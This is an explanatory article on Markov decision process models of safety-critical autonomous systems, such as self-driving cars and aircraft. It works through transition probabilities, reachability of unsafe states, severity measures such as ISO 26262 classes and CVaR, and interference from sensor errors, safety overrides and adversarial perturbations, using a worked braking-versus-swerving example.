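# Markov decision process models of safety-critical autonomous systems: transition, severity and interference functions

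## The basic model: states, actions and transitions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that makes a sequence of choices with partly random results. It consists of states (the situations the system can be in), actions (what it can do in them) and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, whose chains of random states it extends with decisions. Engineers now use it to describe cars, aircraft, robots and software that act without a human making each decision. When such a system can do serious harm, two more functions matter, and both build on the transition probabilities. A severity function rates how bad each outcome is, as a number or a class. An interference function describes influences on the outcome other than the controller, such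 as a gust of wind, an attacker or a safety layer that overrides the controller's choice.

Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* (2002) gives the customary definition: a system is safety-critical if its failure could endanger people's lives, cost a great deal of money or do widespread harm to the environment. The definition depends only on the consequences of failure, so it covers a pacemaker, the flight control of a Boeing 777 and even software that only passes messages. On 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service switched all at once to computer-aided dispatch. The system became practically unusable as demand rose during the day, and Knight sees good reason to think that people died or were harmed because of the delays. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction among autonomous systems. A program that fails at a board game loses the game, but failures of a safety-critical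 system can cause loss of life and property, so it needs extensive validation before deployment.

### States, actions and policies

Written out, an MDP for safety work has these parts:

- S, the set of states, with a starting state s₀.
- A, the set of actions. Some actions may be available only in some states.
- T(s' | s, a), the transition function. It gives the probability that the next state is s' when the system executes action a in state s. For each state and available action, these probabilities add up to 1.

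*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) illustrates this with a robot on a three-by-two grid. In one cell, the robot can try to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.4.

The tuple does not specify which action the system takes. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the controller (the component that runs the policy) chooses an action based on the information available to it. In its most general form, a policy may depend on the whole run so far and may randomise between actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the present state. Once an engineer fixes a memoryless policy, no choices remain and the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain, with one set of probabilities leading out of each state. Engineers compute risks on this chain, which Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) call the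 induced chain in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*.

The word "Markov" stands for an assumption about memory. For every possible history,

P(next state = s' | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t, a_t) = T(s' | s_t, a_t).

Under the Markov property, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state once the present state and action are known. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* compare this with classical mechanics, where a body's positions and momenta, together with the forces on it, are enough to predict its motion, regardless of its earlier motion. The property fails if the state omits the momenta. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose state is its current camera image. Identical images can correspond to different speeds, in which case the same action leads to different places. Whether the Markov property holds therefore depends largely on what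 the modeller includes in the state.

Often the controller cannot observe the state directly and gets only a sensor reading that depends on it. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this case by adding to S, A and T a set of observations and a function that gives the observation each state produces. The transitions are still Markov, but the policy has to choose the same action after any two histories that look alike to the sensors. It therefore usually needs memory, or a belief, which is a probability for each state the system might be in. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the hidden part of the state describes a possible pedestrian behind an obstacle and includes a variable that equals 1 if there is a pedestrian and 0 if there is none. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show why memory can matter by making two cells in their robot's grid indistinguishable. A policy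 that always makes the same move in both cells has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard, but one that uses memory to go east twice and then south has some chance. POMDPs are also harder to analyze. Software can compute the probability of ever reaching a given state in a finite MDP, but for a POMDP it is in general undecidable whether that probability stays under a given bound, so tools compute upper and lower bounds on it instead.

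### The unsafe set and the chance of reaching it

Safety depends mainly on whether a run ever enters the unsafe set U, which contains the states that the system must not enter, or may enter only with a stated small probability. The reachability probability is the probability that a run enters U, either within k steps or ever. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, also defines the minimum and maximum of this probability over all policies, which are the bounds on what any controller could achieve. The probability of avoiding U is one minus the probability of reaching it, so minimising one maximises the other.

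The calculation works backwards from the end. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, write it for the probability of staying safe. Turned round to count failures, with R_k(s) as the probability of entering U within k steps from state s, it reads:

R₀(s) = 1 if s is in U, and 0 otherwise

R_{k+1}(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s'} T(s' | s, a) R_k(s') for s outside U, and 1 for s in U

In words, the chance of trouble within k+1 steps is the chance of trouble within k steps from the next state s', averaged over the possible next states. The Markov property allows this because the chance from s' onward does not depend on how the system got to s'.

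A finite time limit k makes it possible to distinguish systems with different levels of risk. Over an infinite horizon, as Jang and colleagues note, the probability of staying safe is typically zero from every starting state, unless some policy can make the system safe with certainty. Any constant risk per step, however small, eventually leads to a failure, so two systems whose risks differ a thousandfold both have zero probability of staying safe forever.

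### Why the reward often goes

Textbook MDPs also have a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total. Safety models often leave out the reward function. Jang and colleagues describe their robot as an MDP "without the reward term". Kwiatkowska and colleagues label states with terms such as "goal" and "hazard" and treat rewards as optional.

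A single total combines outcomes that people want to keep separate. If it includes both fuel use and crashes, saving enough fuel can offset a crash. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues therefore set separate limits on the probability of reaching bad states and the expected cost of reaching the goal.

Rare accidents also make it hard to choose a penalty. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows this for a car that learns to overtake. An ordinary attempt earns a reward between −1 and 1, and an accident earns −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the expected reward by about pr. When pr is tiny, the learner may do better by driving recklessly and completing more overtakes. To prevent this, r must be much larger than 1/p, which is a billion when p = 10⁻⁹. But the variance of the reward then grows to about pr².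 If r = 10¹⁰, the expected penalty is 10, but the variance is 10¹¹ and the standard deviation is more than 300,000, while the rewards for ordinary attempts differ by at most 2. The learner would also need a billion attempts, on average, to experience one accident.

Their solution was to take safety out of the learned part. A learned policy picks intentions, such as a target speed and which cars to give way to, and a planner with no learned components turns these into a path under hard constraints to stay on the roadway and keep clear of other vehicles' predicted paths. This removes the variance problem but doesn't improve the predictions, and the constraints are only as reliable as those predictions.

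Other researchers keep the reward. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) has a reward and a separate function h(s) that is positive wherever the state is unsafe. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) goes further and recasts the search for safe policies as a long-run average reward problem. In principle that is fine, because the variance argument applies to learning from samples, and anyone with an explicit T can compute the expectation directly.

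### A running example

Consider a vehicle with four states: cruise, conflict (a pedestrian is in or near its path), minor collision and serious collision. It can choose between actions only in conflict, where it can brake or swerve. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| State and action | to cruise | to conflict | to minor collision | to serious collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
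| cruise, continue | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| conflict, brake | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| conflict, swerve | 0.999 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| minor collision, continue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A serious collision ends the run. Let the unsafe set contain only that state, let the policy be "always brake", and start in cruise. The chance of a serious collision within a million steps comes out as follows:

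1. In any one step, a conflict arises with probability 0.001, and braking then ends in a serious collision with probability 0.0001. The product is 0.0000001, or one in ten million.
2. The chance of getting through one step without starting such a sequence is 1 − 0.0000001 = 0.9999999.
3. The chance of getting through a million of them is 0.9999999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is very nearly e^(−0.1), or 0.905.
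4. The chance of at least one serious collision is therefore 1 − 0.905 = 0.095.

This shortcut gives a slight overestimate because each conflict takes up a step, so a million steps contain about 999 conflicts instead of 1,000. The recursion from the previous section accounts for this. It starts with R₁(conflict) = 0.0001, then R₂(cruise) = 0.001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁷, and after a million iterations gives 0.0951, compared with 0.0952 from the shortcut.

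The same calculation gives about 0.39 for always swerving. Every other policy, including one that alternates or tosses a coin, gives a probability between 0.095 and 0.39, so these are the minimum and maximum reachability probabilities for this model. Braking is therefore safer when the unsafe set contains only serious collisions. Swerving is safer if the set also includes minor ones, because the chance of some collision in a million steps is then above 0.9999 with braking and about 0.63 with swerving. The comparison can also depend on how heavily a serious collision is weighted against a minor one, which a severity function specifies.

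The length of a step must also be specified before any of these figures can be applied to real driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have their car decide ten times a second, so a million steps take less than 28 hours of driving. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), a planner for autonomous driving, uses actions that last two seconds, so a million steps take 23 days. A conflict probability of 0.001 per step therefore implies 20 times as many expected conflicts per hour in the first case as in the second.

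### What the choice of states leaves out

Four states are very few. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) uses about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions to model one car, one pedestrian and one crosswalk on a 60-metre stretch of slippery road with a parked truck blocking the view. Every modeller merges situations that differ in reality, and each merge can break the Markov property.

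The most obvious information the model loses is history. Suppose "cruise" covers both quiet streets, where conflicts arise with probability 0.0002 per step, and busy streets, where the probability is 0.005. If the vehicle spends five sixths of its time on quiet streets, the average is the 0.001 in the table. But a vehicle that had a conflict a moment ago is probably on a busy street, and its chance of another in the next cruise step is about 0.0042, four times the table's value. The past therefore helps to predict the future even though the state is still "cruise". *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a five-state example in which merging two states likewise makes both the transitions and the rewards depend on history. According to the tutorial *Brief Introduction to MDPs*, an MDP cannot model such effects directly, and the usual solution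 is to enlarge the state, here by splitting "cruise" in two.

Averaging over streets makes hardly any difference for a vehicle that keeps to the same mix of streets and often moves between them. It still meets about a thousand conflicts in a million steps, so the risk from always braking is still 0.095. If an operator sends the vehicle only to busy streets, that risk is about 0.39. The average from the old routes is then wrong, and nothing in the four-state model shows this.

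Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the vehicle's own motion is Markov but doubt that the behaviour of the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around it is. In 2016 they expected the MDP and its extensions to yield impractical learning algorithms for driving. Others have still used POMDPs to model the intentions of road users. *PORCA* (2018) treats each pedestrian's goal as a hidden variable, with "stop" as one of the options, and infers it from how the pedestrian has moved. *Vec-QMDP* does something similar for all surrounding traffic and keeps planning manageable by allowing only nine manoeuvres and looking eight seconds ahead. This work somewhat weakens the practical objection. The doubt about the probabilities remains, because the belief about what others will do comes from a trajectory predictor, and its errors carry over into the planning.

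Wear is easier to overlook because it is slow. In the table, braking has the same collision probability, 0.0001, on the first step and on the millionth. If wear steadily raised that probability to 0.0003 over the million steps, the average would double and the risk of a serious collision would rise from 0.095 to about 0.18. Adding brake condition to the state would fix this, provided someone knows how the collision probability depends on it.

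That proviso applies to the whole table. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that provable guarantees apply to the model, not to the actual system. For realistic systems, the transition function may not even be written down. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which deals with switching an aircraft to a recovery controller, treats the function as unknown and draws samples from a flight simulator instead. Testing the actual system is also difficult. Knight describes the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. It was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, the same probability (0.0001) as a serious collision under braking. The software passed 48% of its test cases, and for many of the others nobody could determine whether it had passed. Knight considers verification by testing impossible for systems that must be even more dependable.

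The million-step risk of 0.095 follows from 0.0001 by arithmetic, but the 0.0001 itself is hard to check. If the true figure were 0.0002, the million-step risk would be 0.18. In either case, a vehicle that went through a thousand conflicts would most likely have no serious collision, so its record would do little to show which figure is right.

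## Severity functions: how harm is put into numbers

In the running example, the choice between braking and swerving depends on how much worse a serious collision is than a minor one. The transition function does not include this information, so a severity function c assigns each state s a number or class c(s) for how much harm the state involves. When the harm depends on how the system reached the state, for instance on the speed of an impact, the function rates transitions instead.

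ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares this standard with two related ones. ISO 21448, which covers dangerous behaviour by vehicles in which nothing has broken, uses the same definition of risk. ISO 26262 counts only harm to people, while UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts injury to animals and damage to property and the environment. The word "combination" does not specify a formula. Multiplying probability by severity is the obvious choice, but other formulas can rank the same two actions in the opposite order.

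### Yes or no, classes and injury estimates

The simplest severity function is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 everywhere else. If a run stops when it enters the unsafe set, the expected severity is the reachability probability, so the earlier figures of 0.095 for braking and 0.39 for swerving are expected severities under this function. Its weakness is that it treats all unsafe states as equally severe and all other states as harmless.

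Engineers using ISO 26262 rate the severity of each hazard in ordered classes, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). They also rate exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how easily the people involved can still avert the harm). Together, the ratings determine how much the manufacturer must do about the hazard. Controllability is awkward to apply to a car with no driver, since other road users can often do little to avert the harm. The classes also cannot be added, so engineers cannot use them to work out how many S1 injuries are as bad as one S3 injury. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 does not require manufacturers to add up the risk of the whole vehicle. In practice, manufacturers check hazards one at a time, although UL 4600 strongly recommends calculating the total risk.

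Aviation rules link severity classes directly to probabilities. The US rule for small airplanes, *Equipment, systems, and installations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between the average probability of a failure condition and its severity. A major failure condition must be remote, a hazardous one extremely remote and a catastrophic one extremely improbable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was already using the quoted phrase for large airplanes in 1988, in *AC 25.1309-1A*. For large airplanes, FAA guidance sets the limits at 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

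Each step up in class therefore lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100. For probability times severity to be equal at the limits, a catastrophic failure would have to count 10,000 times as much as a major one. But each limit is a separate cap, so a manufacturer cannot make up for too frequent catastrophic failures by having fewer major ones.

The scheme also needs a probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance, exempts emergency lighting and evacuation aids from the rule because an evacuation can have too many causes for anyone to determine its probability. For this equipment, the FAA accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

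Crash statistics allow a finer scale. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, consider an automated car that approaches a stationary car at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It should brake gently and stop five metres short, but its braking cuts out for a time. They calculate the impact speed and convert it into an ISO 26262 class:

| Severity class | Impact speed (m/s) | Total braking interruption (s) |
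| --- | --- | --- |
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 | 2.29 to 2.76 |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 | 2.76 to 3.57 |
| S3 | 10.3 to 15 | 3.57 to 7.83 |

The last column assumes that the interruption comes at the worst moment. In one of their examples, an impact at 6 m/s can result from two interruptions totalling 4 seconds or from a single badly timed one of 2.39 seconds. In the worst case, 1.6 more seconds without brakes raise the impact speed from zero to the speed at which class S3 begins.

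The class boundaries come from injury models. S2, for example, corresponds to a more than 10% chance of serious injury, a threshold reached at about 8.3 m/s according to a separate statistical model. The table is deliberately conservative because it treats the striking car's change of speed as equal to the impact speed, although the change would be about half that if the two cars had the same mass. The figures are for belted people in the front seats of the striking car, so they would understate the harm to pedestrians, who have no belt or crumple zone to protect them.

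### A severity function for motion planning

A planner that compares many possible paths needs a number for each. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, uses a severity function that fits on one line:

c = v² if the vehicle hits a pedestrian at speed v, and 0 if it hits nobody.

For a given vehicle, v² is proportional to kinetic energy. In the paper's example, a car travels at 15 m/s and a group of pedestrians is on the sidewalk 25 metres ahead. With a constant deceleration a, the squared speed on reaching them is 15² − 2 × a × 25, which gives the severities of a collision:

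| Manoeuvre | Severity if a pedestrian steps out | Probability of a collision | Expected severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hold speed | 225 | 0.001 | 0.225 |
| slow gently, at 1 m/s² | 175 | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| brake hard, at 4.5 m/s² | 0 (the car stops in time) | 0 | 0 |
| hold speed, move over 1 metre | 0 (the car passes clear) | 0 | 0 |

Gentle braking makes a collision milder but ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as a sign that the car is giving way. Wongpiromsarn chose the probabilities for illustration. Squaring the impact speed is also a choice, and it makes an impact at 15 m/s count 2.25 times as much as one at 10 m/s. Whether injuries to pedestrians grow at that rate is an empirical question outside the scope of the example.

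In traffic, the planner doesn't know exactly where the other vehicle will be, so it has to average over the possibilities. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) does this with an integral which, stripped of its geometry, is

R = ∫ p(x) s(x) dx.

Here x combines the two vehicles' relative position and heading with the other vehicle's speed, p is the probability density of x, and s is the severity. The integral runs over every x at which the vehicles overlap. The method covers each vehicle with circles and can give each pair of circles its own severity function, so a rear-end collision can have a different severity from a head-on one. If s is constant, the integral equals the probability of a collision times that constant.

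### Four criteria, one vehicle

Let Z be the severity of one conflict in the running example, with Z = 0 for no collision, 1 for a minor collision and w for a serious one. There are at least four ways to judge an action by Z:

- The probability of any harm, P(Z > 0).
- The expected severity E[Z], which is the sum of T(s' | s, a) c(s') over the possible next states s'.
- A constraint on an expected cost. The controller minimises one expected cost while keeping another below a limit. An MDP with such limits is a constrained MDP.
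- The conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of Z over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, place criteria like CVaR between two older traditions, one that looks only at the average and one that looks only at the worst case. The results for a single conflict are:

| Criterion | Brake | Swerve | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
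| probability of any collision | 0.01 | 0.001 | swerve |
| expected severity, w = 10 | 0.0109 | 0.0055 | swerve |
| expected severity, w = 100 | 0.0199 | 0.0505 | brake |
| CVaR over the worst 0.1%, w = 10 | 1.9 | 5.5 | brake |
| worst case, w = 10 | 10 | 10 | neither |

If one serious collision counts as w minor ones, the expected severity is 0.0099 + 0.0001w for braking and 0.0005 + 0.0005w for swerving. The two are equal at w = 23.5, and above that braking has the lower expected severity. People can therefore agree to brake without agreeing on an exact w, even if some set it at 50 and others at 1,000.

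CVaR needs a little more care. Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, give the formula

CVaR = the smallest value, over all ζ, of ζ + E[max(Z − ζ, 0)] / α.

For braking with w = 10 and α = 0.001, the smallest value occurs at ζ = 1 and equals 1 + (0.0001 × 9) / 0.001 = 1.9. In a million conflicts, braking leads on average to 9,900 minor and 100 serious collisions, and swerving to 500 of each. The worst 0.1% is 1,000 conflicts. Under swerving, these include every collision, and their average severity is 5.5. Under braking, they include the 100 serious collisions and 900 of the minor ones, and their average severity is 1.9. The other 9,000 minor collisions are not counted.

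CVaR is often simplified to the average of all outcomes at or above the value at risk (VaR), the mildest outcome within the worst fraction. Wongpiromsarn notes that this works only for a fairly smooth distribution. Here it would give 1.09 for braking instead of 1.9, because it would average all 10,000 collisions. VaR can also mislead, because it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Over the worst 0.2% of conflicts, VaR is 0 for swerving and 1 for braking, but CVaR is 2.75 for swerving and 1.45 for braking.

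With α = 0.1%, CVaR favours braking for every w above 1, so the exact value of w above 1 doesn't affect the decision, but the choice of α does. At w = 10, CVaR favours braking only if α is below about 0.46%, and above that it agrees with the mean. Papers also define α differently. Wang and Chapman use it for the worst fraction of outcomes, as here, while Wongpiromsarn uses it for the remaining fraction, so 0.1% here corresponds to 0.999 in Wongpiromsarn's notation.

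Ahmadi and colleagues argue that expected cost is a reasonable criterion only for judging behaviour over many runs, and that a single mission can fail through one large deviation. This is convincing for a lone planetary rover but less so for a fleet of cars that will go through a million conflicts, because the average then closely predicts the total harm. An operator who still prefers CVaR for a fleet needs another reason, such as distrust of the model's probabilities. Ahmadi and colleagues cite work showing that such risk measures can allow for modelling errors. CVaR is also not additive over several steps, because the worst cases of different steps rarely coincide. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore nest the measure, applying it at each step to that step's cost plus the risk of everything that follows.

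A constraint is another way to avoid choosing w. Suppose the operator wants as few collisions as possible but allows a serious collision in at most 0.0002 of conflicts. Always swerving would exceed this limit, and always braking would cause fewer serious collisions than it allows. The best policy swerves in a randomly chosen quarter of conflicts and brakes in the rest, which brings the probability of a serious collision to exactly 0.0002 and that of any collision to 0.00775. If the limit were below 0.0001, no policy could meet it. Ahmadi and colleagues note that earlier work with CVaR constraints assumed that some policy would meet the limits. Their framework allows both the objective and the limits to be risk measures and includes ordinary constrained MDPs as a special case, but its optimisation problem is harder.

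### What a total leaves out

A single severity scale puts all harm into one distribution, regardless of who suffers it. Koopman and Widen object to this, using the example of a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people died before, 15 of them pedestrians, then 50 would die with the technology, 30 of them pedestrians. Many people would reject the technology despite the lower total.

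Koopman and Widen also object that a harm total doesn't account for how the system behaves. A US safety recall covered one driving automation system because its maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Even if a study showed that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions, Koopman and Widen expect that people would consider a machine built to break traffic law an unreasonable risk, and that the maker could be sued for negligence if the machine hit someone.

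Other cases involve no collision. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis got in their way, and the fire department later put the number at 74. A car that stops because it cannot handle a situation lowers its own risk of a crash but may delay a fire engine. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person. Eleven of the 74 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning but also describe the district as one of the busiest in the country for emergency responders, so the count alone does not show that a robotaxi there was more likely to obstruct a given call.

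They propose redefining safety as meeting a set of constraints, usually including an acceptable total risk. Other constraints might limit the risk that particular groups face or forbid certain behaviour outright. A constrained MDP can express much of this. A modeller can give pedestrians and passengers separate severity functions with separate limits, and can attach a penalty to rolling through a stop sign whether or not anyone is there. Patterns across a fleet fit less well, because one vehicle's state doesn't include where other vehicles have been causing problems. The proposal also doesn't settle how strict each constraint should be, or what to do when no policy satisfies them all.

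Some evidence suggests that risk to road users depends on whose harm a planner counts. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a planner that weighed its travel goals against expected collision severity for its own vehicle, for the other road users, or for both. Compared with counting only its own vehicle, counting both raised that vehicle's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. Counting only the others produced the highest overall risk, because it put the planner's own vehicle in considerable danger. These percentages are changes in the planner's own risk estimates, not in injuries. The other road users never reacted to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those road users were about its next move. The direction of the result is plausible,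 but the percentages may not carry over to real streets.

### Ranking rules instead of adding up harm

Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks rank rules by priority instead of computing a single total. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it does better. Some pairs of rules may be unranked, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals. Each rule also has a risk measure and a threshold, and any risk below the threshold counts as zero. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting preferences never form a cycle.

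In the example with the group on the sidewalk, each of the four manoeuvres is best under some setting of the rules. Avoiding pedestrians ranks first, then keeping to the lane, then traffic flow and passenger comfort, which are not ranked against each other. If the top rule allows a collision probability of 0.001, holding speed is best because it breaks no other rule. With a stricter tolerance, the car should move over if the lane rule allows a deviation of one metre, and brake hard if it does not. Gentle braking is best if the top rule applies to the worst case and allows a severity of 175 but not 225.

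The same thing happens in the running example if serious collisions rank above minor ones. Braking is chosen if the tolerated probability of a serious collision is below 0.0005 per conflict. At 0.0005 or more, both actions satisfy the top rule, and swerving is chosen because it causes fewer minor collisions. The ranking replaces w with a threshold, which is arguably easier for a regulator to state and check. But somebody still has to choose the threshold, and that choice still determines the action.

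### Whether harm can be specified at all

Young (2025) objects more broadly, in *What is Harm?*, that no specification of harm can be complete. Let O be the true classification of situations into harmful and harmless, and K the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures the initial uncertainty about O, and the mutual information I(O; K) measures how much of it the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O; K) < H(O) whenever O is external to the specification. The proof sketch is that an external O contains information that K lacks, whereas a perfect specification would leave no such information.

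The theorem depends on what "external" means. If it means that O contains information missing from K, the theorem assumes its conclusion. If it means only that someone other than the specification's author decides what is harmful, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the author can copy a finite list in full. Young's underlying observation that people disagree about what counts as harm is sound without the theorem.

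That disagreement may matter less for a car. Young suggests that physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm, and the harm a car does is mostly physical. Young also argues that doctors' success without a complete definition of health is little reassurance about AI, partly because AI systems operate across all domains, but a car does not. The questions about cars that Young considers hard include whether passengers should come before pedestrians and how much delay a small gain in safety is worth. These are disagreements about weights, and they matter only if they change the decision. In the running example, that happens only when the proposed weights fall on opposite sides of 23.5.

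Harms that nobody thought to list are a bigger problem for a car. The four-state model has no state for blocking a fire engine, so it assigns that a severity of zero. The model also returns the vehicle straight to cruising after a minor collision. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. No value of w would have made the model flag pulling over as dangerous, because it has no state for a person under the vehicle.

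## Interference functions: when something else changes the action or the outcome

The probabilities in the running example are right only if the vehicle detects the conflict and carries out the action its controller chose. But a sensor can fail, a road can be icy, and an attacker or a safety layer can replace the chosen action. "Interference" is a convenient name for all of these, but unlike "transition" and "severity", it has no single standard definition.

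*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines transition, severity and interference for the same MDP. The transition function is the usual T. Severity is how badly a hazard affects its target, such as a person or the vehicle itself, if the worst transition in that hazard happens. Interference is how badly that transition affects the agent's own goal. Severity and interference are each assigned to a whole hazard, so a planner could not evaluate them state by state. *Towards Responsible AI* uses "interference" in another sense, in the "interference set" of a shield (a safety layer that blocks or replaces actions).

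Research on control under outside influences mostly uses terms other than "interference", such as disturbance, perturbation, attack and override. In a broad sense that covers all of these, an interference function describes how anything other than the controller changes the observation, the executed action or the next state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) divides these changes more finely, separating changes to the current state, the transition and the next state. All three alter what follows an action, so they can be treated together as interference with the outcome.

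### What the controller observes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are wrong. The paper's model, the state-adversarial MDP, adds an adversary ν to a standard MDP. In state s, the controller receives ν(s) and picks its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the next state still depends on the true s. The adversary may choose only from a set B(s), typically the states within the sensor's margin of error. It picks the allowed observation that does the most damage, whereas in a POMDP misleading observations occur with fixed probabilities.

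For a fixed policy, the worst case is no harder to compute than before. Turned round to count failures, the recursion for a state s outside the unsafe set becomes

R_{k+1}(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_{s'} T(s' | s, a) R_k(s').

Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the best policy for the ordinary MDP gets no reward once the adversary misreports the states, while a policy that acts at random still gets some. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that randomised policies may be difficult to explain to practitioners, because they leave part of the decision to a random number generator.

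Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss in expected reward is at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that a false observation can cause. If rewards are discounted by 1% per step, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward. The expected total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times that reward, so this bound is informative only if action probabilities shift by less than about 1%. It is more useful as a guide to training. Penalising such shifts made learned controllers considerably more robust to strong attacks in games and simulated control tasks.

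In the running example, a vehicle that mistakes a conflict for cruising will continue. The modeller has to add a row for this to the table, which omits continuing in a conflict because no sensible controller would choose it. Suppose that continuing ends in a serious collision with probability 0.1 and that the sensors miss one conflict in 1,000. For a vehicle that brakes whenever it notices a conflict, the probability of a serious collision per conflict is 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.1, or about 0.0002, twice what it would be with perfect sensors. An adversary who could hide every conflict would raise this probability to 0.1.

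Random perception errors fit into an ordinary MDP with a larger state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines the true state, the observation (such as a camera image) and the state that the perception software infers from it into one state. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) looks for the largest change in the observation function that keeps the worst-case loss within a set limit. In one version, an adversary chooses the change once and cannot alter it later. With a limit of 0.0002 serious collisions per conflict, the vehicle's sensors could miss about one conflict in 1,000.

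### Which action the system executes

Let I(a' | s, a) be the probability that the system executes a' when the controller has chosen a in state s. Without interference, I is 1 for a' = a and 0 otherwise. The effective transition function is

T_I(s' | s, a) = Σ_{a'} I(a' | s, a) T(s' | s, a').

Suppose the controller in the running example always swerves and an override turns swerving into braking, but misses 10% of cases. After a conflict, the probability of a serious collision is

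0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00014.

With the override, the risk of a serious collision over a million steps is 0.13, compared with 0.39 without it and 0.095 for a vehicle that always brakes. The tenth of conflicts that the override misses accounts for more than a third of the serious collisions.

Whether the override is an improvement depends on the severity function. The override raises the probability of a minor collision from 0.0005 to 0.00896 per conflict. If a serious collision counts as much as ten minor ones, expected severity nearly doubles, from 0.0055 to 0.0104. The override lowers expected severity only if a serious collision counts for more than 23.5 minor ones, the threshold given earlier.

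The figure of 0.00014 is also correct only if the override's misses are unrelated to how dangerous swerving is. The override may well miss the conflicts in which swerving is most dangerous. In an extreme case, every serious collision from swerving would fall within the missed 10%. The override would then prevent none of them and would add the risk from braking in the other 90%, for a total of 0.0005 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00059, compared with 0.0005 without an override.

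Hostile interference can produce the same probabilities. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), an adversary takes control with probability α and performs the worst possible action. If the vehicle's controller always brakes and the adversary makes it swerve in 10% of conflicts, the probability of a serious collision is again 0.00014. An engineer who knew only the effective transition function could not tell whether the safety layer sometimes fails or an attacker sometimes intervenes, and these problems need very different remedies.

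Steering angles and throttle settings vary continuously, so an adversary can also change an action slightly instead of replacing it. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) models the executed action as a + δ, where each component of δ is bounded in size, and trains the policy against the adversary that most reduces the policy's reward.

### What follows the action

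Even if the controller sees the right state and the system executes the right action, a disturbance x can change the result. The transition function then becomes T(s' | s, a, x). If x has a known probability p(x | s), averaging removes it:

T(s' | s, a) = Σ_x p(x | s) T(s' | s, a, x).

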